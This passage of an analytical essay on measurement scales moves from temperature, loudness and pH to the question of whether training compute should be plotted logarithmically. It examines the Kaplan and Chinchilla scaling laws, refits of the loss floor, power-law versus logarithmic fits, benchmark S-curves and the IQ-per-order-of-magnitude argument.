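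The logarithmic temperature scale does simplify the law it came from, because on that scale the efficiency of a perfect engine depends only on the difference between the two temperatures. Physicists still write ln T where it helps, as in the formula for the entropy of a gas, but if temperature were measured on the logarithmic scale, they would have to undo the logarithm in most other formulas.

Neither definition could be used directly to build a thermometer, because nobody can build a perfect engine. Thomson argued that a thermometer using an ideal gas would follow the second scale exactly. He and James Joule then estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by measuring how much they cool when forced through a porous plug. The reasoning was circular, because measuring the cooling required a thermometer, but the corrections were small, so a slightly inaccurate thermometer was good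 enough to estimate them.

### Loudness, decibels and pH

Psychologists who tried to measure sensation also arrived at two scales related by a logarithm, but they had no comparable body of laws to help them choose. Under Fechner's logarithmic law, each just noticeable difference adds one unit of sensation. If a listener notices a change whenever the power of a sound rises by 25%, a sound that is n units higher in sensation has 1.25ⁿ times the power.

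Stevens's power law has an exponent of roughly 0.3 for loudness against sound power, so a tenfold rise in power doubles the loudness. As the power goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, Stevens's measure goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, while Fechner's rises by about 10 units with each step. Fechner's measure is therefore a logarithm of Stevens's, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

Stevens defended his scale as useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that listeners' reports on this scale follow a simple rule, loudness = volume × density, where volume is how large a sound seems. This is a weak argument for choosing his scale over Fechner's, because taking logarithms gives an equally simple sum, log loudness = log volume + log density. The physicist Norman Campbell rejected both scales. He argued that nobody can lay sensations end to end like rods, and that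 no regularity in psychology was universal enough to be a law from which a measure could be derived. The debate over whether sensation is measurable lasted nearly a century.

Other sciences use logarithmic scales without this dispute. The decibel level of a sound is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its power relative to a reference, and pH is minus the base-10 logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions (strictly, of their activity). Sound power and hydrogen ion concentration both range very widely. The loudest sounds people can bear carry about 10¹² times as much power as the faintest they can hear, and going from pH 14 to pH 0 is a 10¹⁴-fold increase. By contrast, boiling water is only 1.37 times as hot as freezing water in kelvins, so a logarithmic scale would save little space for everyday temperatures.

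Decibels and pH also suit common calculations and instruments. A wall that lets through a thousandth of the sound reduces it by 30 decibels, however loud it is, and two such walls in a row reduce it by 60. A pH electrode's voltage changes by about 59 millivolts per pH unit at 25 °C, so the instrument responds directly to the logarithm.

When quantities add, however, people go back to the linear numbers. Two machines that each make 60 decibels of noise make 63 decibels together. Equal volumes of strong acid at pH 2 and pH 4 mix to about pH 2.3, because mixing averages their hydrogen ion concentrations rather than their pH values. Engineers and chemists can keep both scales because power and concentration have their own units, and anyone can convert between the scales.

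### Does a simpler scale tell us anything about the world?

Conventionalists hold that some choices behind a measurement have no true answer. The physicist Ernst Mach applied this view to thermometers. Fluids expand at different and uneven rates, so mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree about which rises in temperature are equal. Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until someone chose a standard.

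Realists reply that scientists spend much of their effort on reducing measurement error, which makes little sense if the measurement procedure defines the quantity. Poincaré's account of the tides offers an answer. Astronomers could call the Earth a bad clock because treating it as a good one would complicate mechanics. They did not need to assume that there is a true time that clocks measure.

Agreement between different procedures is harder to explain away. Realists say that thermometers agree because they respond to the same facts. A conventionalist can choose a scale that makes any one steadily rising relation straight, but then has no freedom left to fit the others. If the same scale also simplifies nine other relations, convention doesn't explain why. In Carnap's example of clocks, people chose to call pendulums regular, but that choice did not make springs and planets keep time with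 them.

Eddon argues that Ellis and another philosopher, Peter Milne, were too quick to infer that a quantity is conventional because the choice of numbers for it is conventional. Milne considered rods of 1, 2, 4 and 5 inches. The 2-inch rod sticks out beyond the 1-inch rod by as much as the 5-inch rod sticks out beyond the 4-inch rod. In dinches the rods measure 1, 4, 16 and 25, so subtraction gives differences of 3 and 9. Milne concluded that whether two differences are equal depends on how we measure them. Eddon replies that the pieces sticking out are equally long whatever numbers we assign to the rods, and that subtracting dinches doesn't represent those lengths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, even the realists Chris Swoyer and Joel Michell agree that the choice among the numerical structures that could represent an additive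 quantity is arbitrary.

Eddon seems right about rods, but the argument has limits. Milne also used temperature, with a scale from John Dalton that is logarithmically related to the absolute one, and Eddon answers him in the same way. But there are two physical ways to find the midpoint between freezing and boiling. Mixing equal amounts of water at those two temperatures puts it near 323 kelvins. Dividing the drop from boiling to freezing into two steps of equal engine efficiency puts it at 319. Both results are facts about the world, but they don't determine which temperature to call halfway. Eddon concedes that the relations among lengths do not by themselves explain why inches represent them better than dinches. For AI capability, the difficulty begins earlier, because there is no accepted test, comparable to laying two rods side by side, for whether two gaps in capability are equal.

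How simple a theory seems also depends on the language it is written in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a circle, which is r = a in polar coordinates and x² + y² = a² in Cartesian ones. For any two different functions, some change of coordinates makes the first straight and the second curved, and another does the reverse. The rule "choose the scale on which the law is simplest" may therefore be circular, because the scale helps determine what counts as simple.

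The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem also arises outside geometry. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed later. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. In this vocabulary, "all emeralds are green" describes a switch from grue to bleen, so "all emeralds are grue" sounds simpler.

One proposed remedy is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, which matters little for large amounts of data. But no algorithm can compute this length in general, and the constant can easily exceed the difference in length between two short formulas, such as a logarithm and a power law.

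Norton gives a better answer in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, arguing that appeals to simplicity work only when they stand in for facts about the system. For example, a signal fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing material, so its strength plotted against distance is a straight line on a log-y chart. If it instead spreads out through empty space, it weakens with the square of the distance, which gives a straight line with a slope of −2 on a log-log chart. Knowing that the signal is being absorbed is therefore a reason to use a log-y chart, but someone who chooses that chart because the line came out straight has only a hypothesis about the process and still needs evidence for it.

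Norton's account also explains why judgments of simplicity change. Soon after the eclipse tests of 1919, the astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that general relativity was too complicated for him. Mathematicians then developed a language that suited the theory, and in 1973 a standard textbook described general relativity as having the simplest geometric foundation of any theory.

### Three tests

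Three tests can help separate a scale that fits the world from one that merely straightens a line.

A change of scale should reduce the number of free parameters in the whole theory, counting any that the new scale adds. Karl Popper equated simplicity with ease of refutation. Three points can refute the claim that a relation is a straight line, y = a + bx, but it takes at least four to refute a parabola, which has one more parameter. Stretching an axis by a different amount between each pair of points can make any rising data straight, but the stretched axis has about as many parameters as there are points, and it predicts nothing. Taking the logarithm of a ratio scale such as compute adds no parameter, while taking log(x + c), with c chosen to fit, adds one. Counting parameters is a good way to expose flexible rescalings, but it doesn't help choose between two fixed ones, such as T and ln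 T, because in suitable units the gas law has the same number of constants in both.

The simple form should also hold for data that wasn't used to choose the scale. Norton simulated measurements of a true relation y = x, with very little noise and x between 0 and 0.9. He then replaced x with z = arcsin x, which turns the true relation into y = sin z, and fitted polynomials in z. Straight-line, quadratic, cubic and quartic curves all matched the data well within the original range, giving little sign that z was a poor choice, but all went wrong as soon as he extended them beyond it. For training compute, this means choosing the axes using smaller models and then checking whether larger ones fall on the same line. The larger models must use far more compute than the smaller ones, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range.

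Finally, independent instruments should agree on the spacing of the scale as well as the order. Agreement on order can't settle the scale, because T and ln T give the same order, as do mercury and alcohol thermometers. Ellis held that it does show that the procedures measure the same quantity. Thomson cited stronger evidence from the French physicist Victor Regnault, who found that thermometers filled with air at different pressures, or with different gases, gave almost identical readings between and beyond the fixed points. The exceptions were gases close to condensing, such as sulphurous acid (sulphur dioxide), which was a known cause of deviation.

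Agreement is weak evidence for a scale, however, if the rival scale would have produced it too. Stevens also relied on experiments in which people matched one sensation to another, such as brightness to loudness. If both sensations follow power laws, the matched light and sound intensities are related by a power law. But if both sensations are logarithmic, a match means that a·ln I = b·ln J + c for intensities I and J, so I is proportional to J^(b/a), which is also a power law. The matching experiments therefore can't show whether Fechner or Stevens was right. Similarly, agreement between two capability indices is weak evidence if both are built on the same assumed S-shaped curve between ability and test scores, because that assumption would give them similar spacing even if it were wrong.

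## Is the relation between training compute and loss simpler on logarithmic axes?

Loss is well suited to these tests because it has an exact definition and researchers have measured it on models whose training compute differs by a factor of about a hundred million.

### A straight line over eight orders of magnitude

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. These counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the team measured loss on text held back from training. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest loss that any size of model reached. Over roughly eight orders of magnitude, the results followed a power law:

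L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days and C₀ is a constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ in the same unit. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 after one petaflop/s-day, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. In an essay for Forethought, Ord treats this as a sign of very poor returns.

The line is this clean partly because of what the team chose to count. They left out the embeddings, and one reason they gave was that models of different depths then fell on a single trend. They also excluded networks with one layer, because the change from one layer to two left a visible lump in the curve. They had trained every model on batches of about half a million tokens, which wastes compute for some models, so they estimated how much compute each result would have needed with much smaller batches. Without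 this correction the exponent is 0.057. Separate fits of loss against model size and training steps support the law, since they predicted an exponent of 0.054, close to the one measured with the correction.

The line can't continue forever, because even the best possible model couldn't always predict the next word. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but their own formulas conflicted at larger amounts of compute. They concluded that training text should grow with compute only as C^0.26. With so little extra text, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03 under their law for limited data, which is slower than their compute law predicted. The two laws met at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4's estimated compute is 23 times that figure.

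To guess how the curve would level off, the team imagined adding random tokens to every text. No model could learn to predict them, so they would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The difference between a model's loss and the loss due to this noise would then measure performance better than the loss itself.

### A floor under the loss

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put such a floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

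L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the average error an ideal predictor of the text would still make. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite time on finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

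The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, because Gopher's extra parameters reduce the loss less than Chinchilla's extra tokens do. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all the team's tests.

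To relate loss to compute alone, we can use C ≈ 6ND and choose the best N and D for each C. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the formula becomes

L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is a constant. With the published values, γ is 0.15. On log-log axes this curve has a slope of −γ(L − E)/L at each point, so it flattens as L approaches E. Subtracting E first gives a straight line with slope −γ, but nobody observes E directly, so it has to come from the fit.

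Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their data on log-log axes. They took the lowest loss at each amount of compute and fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of these points, and the lines led to different predictions. A floor on the loss would cause such a bend, although other things could too.

### How well do the data determine the floor?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit without access to the original data. They took the positions and colours of 245 points from the image file of a published chart, in which colour stood for loss, and recovered each loss to within about 0.01. They then set aside five runs with very few tokens for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240:

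| | Published | Refitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the earlier 1.94. But the part above the floor, which is the most that additional compute could remove, is considerably smaller, at 0.16 instead of 0.25.

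The original fit had two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The early stopping also explains why they reported such a narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

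A second reconstruction, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), used 115 points and produced an interval about 0.045 wide. Its central estimate of about 0.50 still supports the original advice to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

An error of 0.12 in the floor greatly changes the apparent exponent. Suppose the refitted formula is exactly right, so that E is 1.817 and γ is 0.178. The table shows the exponent we would measure over three ranges of compute after subtracting different floors.

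| Floor subtracted | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1.817 (correct) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In the lowest range, the three floors give similar exponents, and the error becomes obvious only with much more compute. With no floor, the average slope from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP is 0.053, close to Kaplan's 0.050, though the match is partly luck because the range and the text differ. Still, it shows that an exponent of 0.05 for the loss and one of 0.18 for the loss above a floor can describe the same models. But a straight log-log line through the losses at 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP predicts a loss of 1.31 at 10²⁶ FLOP, well below the floor, while the formula that generated those losses gives 1.88.

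The same problem appears in real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. The floor in such a fit includes the penalty for limited data, B/D^β, as well as E, so its value depends on what the experimenters held fixed. The paper recommends fitting a curve on log-log axes, because subtracting the floor first requires an extremely accurate value for it, which often can only be found by fitting the whole curve.

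### Power law or logarithm?

Even without a floor, a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm. If C is compute as a multiple of some starting amount and the loss starts at 1, then

C^(−0.05) = e^(−0.05·ln C) = 1 − 0.05·ln C + (0.05·ln C)²/2 − …

The first two terms are a logarithmic law, and the rest stay small until ln C is large.

| Increase in compute | Power law, C^(−0.05) | Logarithm, 1 − 0.05·ln C |
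|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 10⁴ | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 10⁶ | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| 10⁸ | 0.398 | 0.079 |

The logarithmic curve reaches zero at about 5 × 10⁸ times the starting compute and then turns negative. Loss can't be negative, so the curve can only describe a limited range of compute.

The table makes the two laws look easier to tell apart than they are, because it fixes the logarithm's slope at the start. In practice, researchers would fit both the slope and the starting value to all the data. A logarithm fitted this way stays within 0.003 of the power law over two orders of magnitude and within 0.021 over six, or 0.012 and 0.086 for a loss that starts at 4. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed. The difference between the laws is therefore smaller than this variation over two orders of magnitude,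 and about four times as large over six. One experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues used nine fixed compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a range of under three orders of magnitude. Data from that range alone could hardly distinguish a pure power law from a logarithm.

Statisticians in other fields have warned against inferring a power law from a straight line on log-log axes. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 random values from each of three distributions. All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes, though only one came from a power law. They concluded that straightness is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a power law. A high r² is also weak evidence, because quite different curves can have one.

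They then tested 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, including city populations, earthquakes and wars. They rated the support for a power law as good in only one, the frequencies of words in English. In ten others, a power law fitted but so did other curves. In another ten, a power law that drops off faster at the top end fitted better. They found no support for a power law in the remaining three.

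Clauset and colleagues' advice to fit the rival curves too, and compare them, also applies to scaling laws. Their tests don't apply directly, because they studied how often values of each size occur, while a scaling law relates one quantity to another.

### Formulas with more bends

The Chinchilla formula is still "arguably the most popular" for fitting loss, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). To model loss against compute alone, researchers often keep only the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit a power law plus a floor, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several rival formulas, and some researchers have recently needed more than one power law.

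*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

Here a is a floor common to all the methods, and each method has its own values for the other four constants. The term with the larger exponent matters most at low compute but shrinks faster as compute grows, leaving mainly the other term. The curve therefore bends on log-log axes even after we subtract the floor. Part of the case for this form is theoretical, since even a simplified mathematical model of scaling leads to a sum of this kind.

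Language models have a floor on their loss because text is partly unpredictable. Many models in materials science learn from the results of physics calculations, so enough data and parameters should in principle bring their error to zero. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas using a score that penalises formulas for extra parameters. The best formula for how error changes with the amount of data had no floor, but its exponent changed partway along, so the relation can bend on logarithmic axes even when the floor is known.

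*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local empirical model for this reason, since its slope can differ between experimental regimes.

### How much do the logarithms simplify?

The logarithm of compute adds no free parameters, but another scale also works. The Chinchilla formula again gives a straight line if we plot the loss on a linear axis against C^(−γ), and the line meets the vertical axis at E. That chart requires an estimate of γ instead of E. The logarithm is more practical because methods with different exponents can share one chart, whereas C^(−γ) would need a different horizontal axis for each exponent.

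The case for a logarithmic loss axis is weaker. Plotting the logarithm of the loss L adds no parameter, but the line is straight only over a limited range. Subtracting a loss floor E first, and plotting the logarithm of L − E, extends that range but adds a parameter. The extra parameter is reasonable when the same floor applies to many models and training methods, because E then has a meaning of its own and can't be adjusted separately for each curve. However, the fit becomes harder to check as models improve. On the refitted formula, the floor makes up 52% of the loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 97% at 10²⁶, so at the high end a small error in E causes a large relative error in L − E.

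Straight lines have a mixed record on data from larger models. Kaplan and colleagues also found a power law for the best model size at each level of compute, which implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models at 10²¹ FLOP, one with the 4.7 billion parameters recommended by this law and one with the 2.8 billion recommended by their own analysis. The smaller model reached a lower loss. They traced part of the error in the earlier law to the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. Kaplan's runs had all lowered it on the same schedule, however much text they used, and this made short training look worse than it was. The points had fallen close to a straight line, but its slope was wrong for properly trained models. Chinchilla was a better test of the newer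 formula, although Hoffmann's team acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at Chinchilla's scale and none at intermediate scales.

There is also no settled explanation of why the loss should follow a power law. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the cause as unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues based the form of their two penalties on known results for simpler networks and for optimisation. Those results suggested exponents of one half, but the measured exponents were clearly lower, so theory gave some support to the formula's shape but not to the fitted exponents.

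Different measurements of loss give similar exponents. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and the loss fell with nearly the same exponent as on the kind of text the models were trained on. They also expected a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, to multiply all the losses by roughly the same factor, which would shift a log-log line up or down without changing its slope.

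This agreement holds only if everyone measures loss. Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On one standard text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of 8% in perplexity but 4% in loss. Perplexity doesn't follow a power law in compute if loss does. Plotting perplexity on a logarithmic axis produces the same curve as plotting loss on a linear one.

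## Is benchmark performance simpler against the logarithm of compute?

Most people care about loss only as a guide to what models can do, and benchmarks test that more directly. A popular view is that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. In the blog post "Three Observations", Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and compute for running the model.

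The logarithm of compute depends on the unit, so a sensible reading of Altman's claim is that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He added that the scaling laws behind this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But the laws known to be that accurate predict loss, and he didn't name a measure of intelligence.

### The shortest description

A more detailed argument for the same view dates from 2026. Models score poorly on a new benchmark, then improve quickly, then level off near the top. Scores usually take between six months and two years to rise from 10% to 90%, and about a year on average. Effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so this rise takes about one order of magnitude of effective compute for a typical benchmark, and between half an order and two for most. According to the argument, the curves are logistic, symmetrical and similar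 in width when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. On a linear axis they would be lopsided, and their widths would grow in proportion to compute. Log compute therefore gives the shortest description of the curves, which on this view makes it the natural scale for intelligence.

We can test the claim about shape by writing out the curve. Let p be the share of questions a model gets right, C₅₀ the compute at which it gets half of them right, and k the steepness. A logistic curve in ln C is

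p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(ln C − ln C₅₀)))

Since e^(k·ln C) is just C^k, this is the same as

p = C^k/(C^k + C₅₀^k)

The second formula contains no logarithm, has the same two constants and is no longer than the first. Pharmacologists call it the Hill equation and use it to describe how a drug's effect grows with the dose. It implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (C/C₅₀)^k. So scores are logistic in log compute exactly when the odds follow a power law in compute.

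Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If that happens over one order of magnitude of compute, then 10^k = 81 and k is about 1.9. On a linear axis the curve is then lopsided, since the climb from 50% to 90% takes 3.2 times as much extra compute as the climb from 10% to 50%. If it takes two orders of magnitude, k is 0.95, and on a linear axis the curve flattens from the start instead of forming an S. These linear charts look less tidy than the logarithmic one, but the curves they show don't take longer to describe.

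The case for the log axis therefore has to rest on the similar widths. If all benchmarks share one value of k, that k and one C₅₀ per benchmark describe every curve. We can also write this without logarithms, since it only means that scores depend on the ratio C/C₅₀. It does rule out scores that depend on the difference C − C₅₀, which would give the curves equal widths on a linear axis. Hardly anyone would propose such a rule. Suppose models master one benchmark between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. The rule implies that the same extra 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP would be enough to master a benchmark near GPT-4's training compute, where it is an increase of only 0.0045%.

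Loss is a more serious alternative to log compute. Suppose scores were logistic in loss, with the same width in loss for every benchmark. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, loss falls by 0.25 between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it is only 0.14 above its floor. A benchmark that requires a 0.25 fall in loss would take one order of magnitude more compute if progress began at 10²⁰ FLOP, but no amount would be enough if progress began at 10²⁴. Equal widths in loss would therefore mean greater widths in log compute for benchmarks where progress begins at higher compute, so finding similar widths in log compute would be evidence against loss as the simpler scale. It would not be evidence against the logarithm of loss above its floor, which falls linearly with log compute and so gives models the same relative spacing.

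### Where the similar widths come from

A critic of the argument objected that benchmarks are built to produce these curves. Nobody publishes a test that current models already pass, and designers set the difficulty so that the test will stay useful for a while. The curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the curves have about the same slope on a logarithmic scale and very different widths on a linear one, so he was only choosing the simpler description.

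That reply doesn't answer the objection, which was about why the widths are similar. If designers want a benchmark to last a year or two, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then that goal alone leads to widths of one or two orders of magnitude. The widths would then be little evidence of how capability depends on compute.

A bigger problem is that the widths on the horizontal axis come from dates, which the argument converts into compute by assuming a constant rate of growth. The logarithm of anything that grows exponentially is a straight line in time, so the logarithm of AI companies' spending would fit equally well if spending had grown at a steady rate. To find out whether compute is the right variable, we need to compare models from about the same date that were trained with different amounts of compute.

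The width also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose every question goes from 10% to 90% over exactly one order of magnitude, but half the questions have their midpoint at 10²² FLOP and the other half at 10²⁴. The benchmark score then takes 2.6 orders of magnitude to go from 10% to 90%, and over the middle order of magnitude it rises only from 45% to 55%. An average of logistic curves with different midpoints is not logistic, so a benchmark's curve may not be logistic even if the curve for each question is.

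The widths also vary fourfold, from half an order of magnitude to two orders of magnitude, which corresponds to values of k from 3.8 to 0.95.

### From IQ points to orders of magnitude

The same argument also leads to an estimate of how IQ rises with compute. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that infer people's ability and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. It usually assumes that the chance of a right answer is a logistic curve in ability. For a typical question, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over 25 to 70 IQ points, or about 50. Scores on a typical AI benchmark rise from 10% to 90% over one order of magnitude of effective compute. Equating the two gives about 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, with a stated range of 25 to 100. At that rate, doubling compute every two years would add about 7 IQ points a year, and going from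 IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude.

The inputs allow a wider range than the one stated, from 12.5 points per order of magnitude (25 points over two orders) to 140 (70 points over half an order).

The reasoning also has a gap, because IRT models of human test results contain no compute. They only use who answered which questions correctly, so they fit equally well whether ability rises with the logarithm of some resource or with a small power of it. The curves for people and machines are both logistic because statisticians assume that shape in both cases. To draw conclusions about machines from the human results, we would have to show that machines' ability scores rise linearly with log compute, and that the questions rank in the same order of difficulty for both. A direct test would give people and models of known training compute the same unpublished questions and compare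 the widths.

The exchange rate also gives an odd result for humans. Three standard deviations either side of the average is a span of 90 IQ points, which at this rate is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. Human brains don't differ in size or energy use by anything like that. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* compares machine scaling laws with differences between people, a question the essay describes as a long-standing confusion. One commenter on the essay points out that brain scans predict intelligence from far more than volume, and lists the insulation of nerve fibres, mitochondrial function and general health among the things that should matter. People may therefore differ in something more like algorithmic efficiency, which effective compute is supposed to include. But nobody has measured that multiplier for brains, so the factor of 60 restates the exchange rate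 and doesn't test it.

Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives IQ tests to AI models, offers a rough check. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude, below the stated range. The usual defence is that models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which stretches out their progress on a whole test. That is probably true, but it also means that a difficulty scale built for people doesn't transfer well to machines. IQ also has several definitions, some of which force scores into a bell curve, and the argument's author later conceded that the comparison with IQ was unjustified.

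### Chess, Go and the weather

Other fields have longer records of compute and performance. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected them for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They mostly measured the compute that programs use while running, rather than training compute. They fitted performance against log compute, then log performance against log compute, which tests for a power law. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, whose differences predict the results of games.

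| | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | R² of the logarithmic fit | R² of the power-law fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Oil drilling at BP | 43 percentage points more successes | 0.85 | 0.78 |

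Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains in performance take exponential growth in compute, whereas economists usually assume a power law. It is hard to tell the two apart from their own numbers. The power laws have exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and as with loss, a power law with an exponent that small looks a lot like a logarithm. The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because one measures how well a line fits performance and the other how well a line fits the logarithm of performance. The protein-folding result is based on five data points.

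Neither the logarithmic fit nor the power law holds forever. The average error of the three-day forecast was 3.0 °F in 2017. It would reach zero after about nine more orders of magnitude of computing power on the logarithmic fit, but on the power law it would fall by 8% with each order of magnitude and never reach zero. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so at 43 percentage points per order of magnitude, its drilling success rate should have risen by 228 points. The 43-point estimate makes sense only because Thompson and colleagues first removed a downward trend of 14 points a year, which they attributed to the easy wells running out.

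In chess, there is a reason to expect a logarithm, which is better evidence than a good fit alone. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Search depth therefore rises with the logarithm of compute, and if each extra move of depth adds about the same number of Elo points, the rating does too. Similar reasoning for weather forecasts suggests a power law. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much compute, so the distance between grid points shrinks as C^(−1/3), where C is compute.

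These records share a weakness with the benchmark curves. Compute and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a fit on compute alone also attributes gains from better algorithms to compute. Thompson and colleagues estimate that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but they also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would play at Kasparov's level. They rely on experiments in each field to show that compute does improve results, but those experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

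### Three S-curves for language models

Researchers who train their own models can hold the methods fixed and change only the compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was an early example. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It fitted a power law to this average on smaller models and used the fit to forecast the results of models with up to a thousand times as much compute. The average changed smoothly, although larger models did worse on some problems.

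Most later work relates compute to benchmark performance in two steps, using loss as the intermediate measure. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers first fit loss against compute, often using the loss on the benchmark's own questions, and then fit benchmark performance against that loss. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 used an S-curve for the second step.

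Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, cut out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, tested them on twelve benchmarks, and fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They had ruled out a simple power law for accuracy because it would flatten from the start, while several of their curves first bend upwards.

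All three formulas give an S-curve on a logarithmic compute axis, but only one of the curves is symmetrical. In the table, each formula is set to rise from 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 90% at 10²⁴ FLOP, using the refitted Chinchilla formula for the loss.

| Compute (FLOP) | Logistic in log compute | Krajewski's formula | Logistic in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10²¹ | 25% | 34% | 41% |
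| 10²² | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 10²³ | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| 10²⁴ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10²⁶ | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The lopsided curves rise early and then approach the top slowly, and the one based on loss can never pass 96%, because loss has a floor. If either is right, the curve doesn't have the symmetry that was supposed to favour log compute. The direct formula still gives one reason to use the logarithm, because ln(−ln Q) is a straight line in ln C, so multiplying compute by ten multiplies −ln Q by the same factor at any scale.

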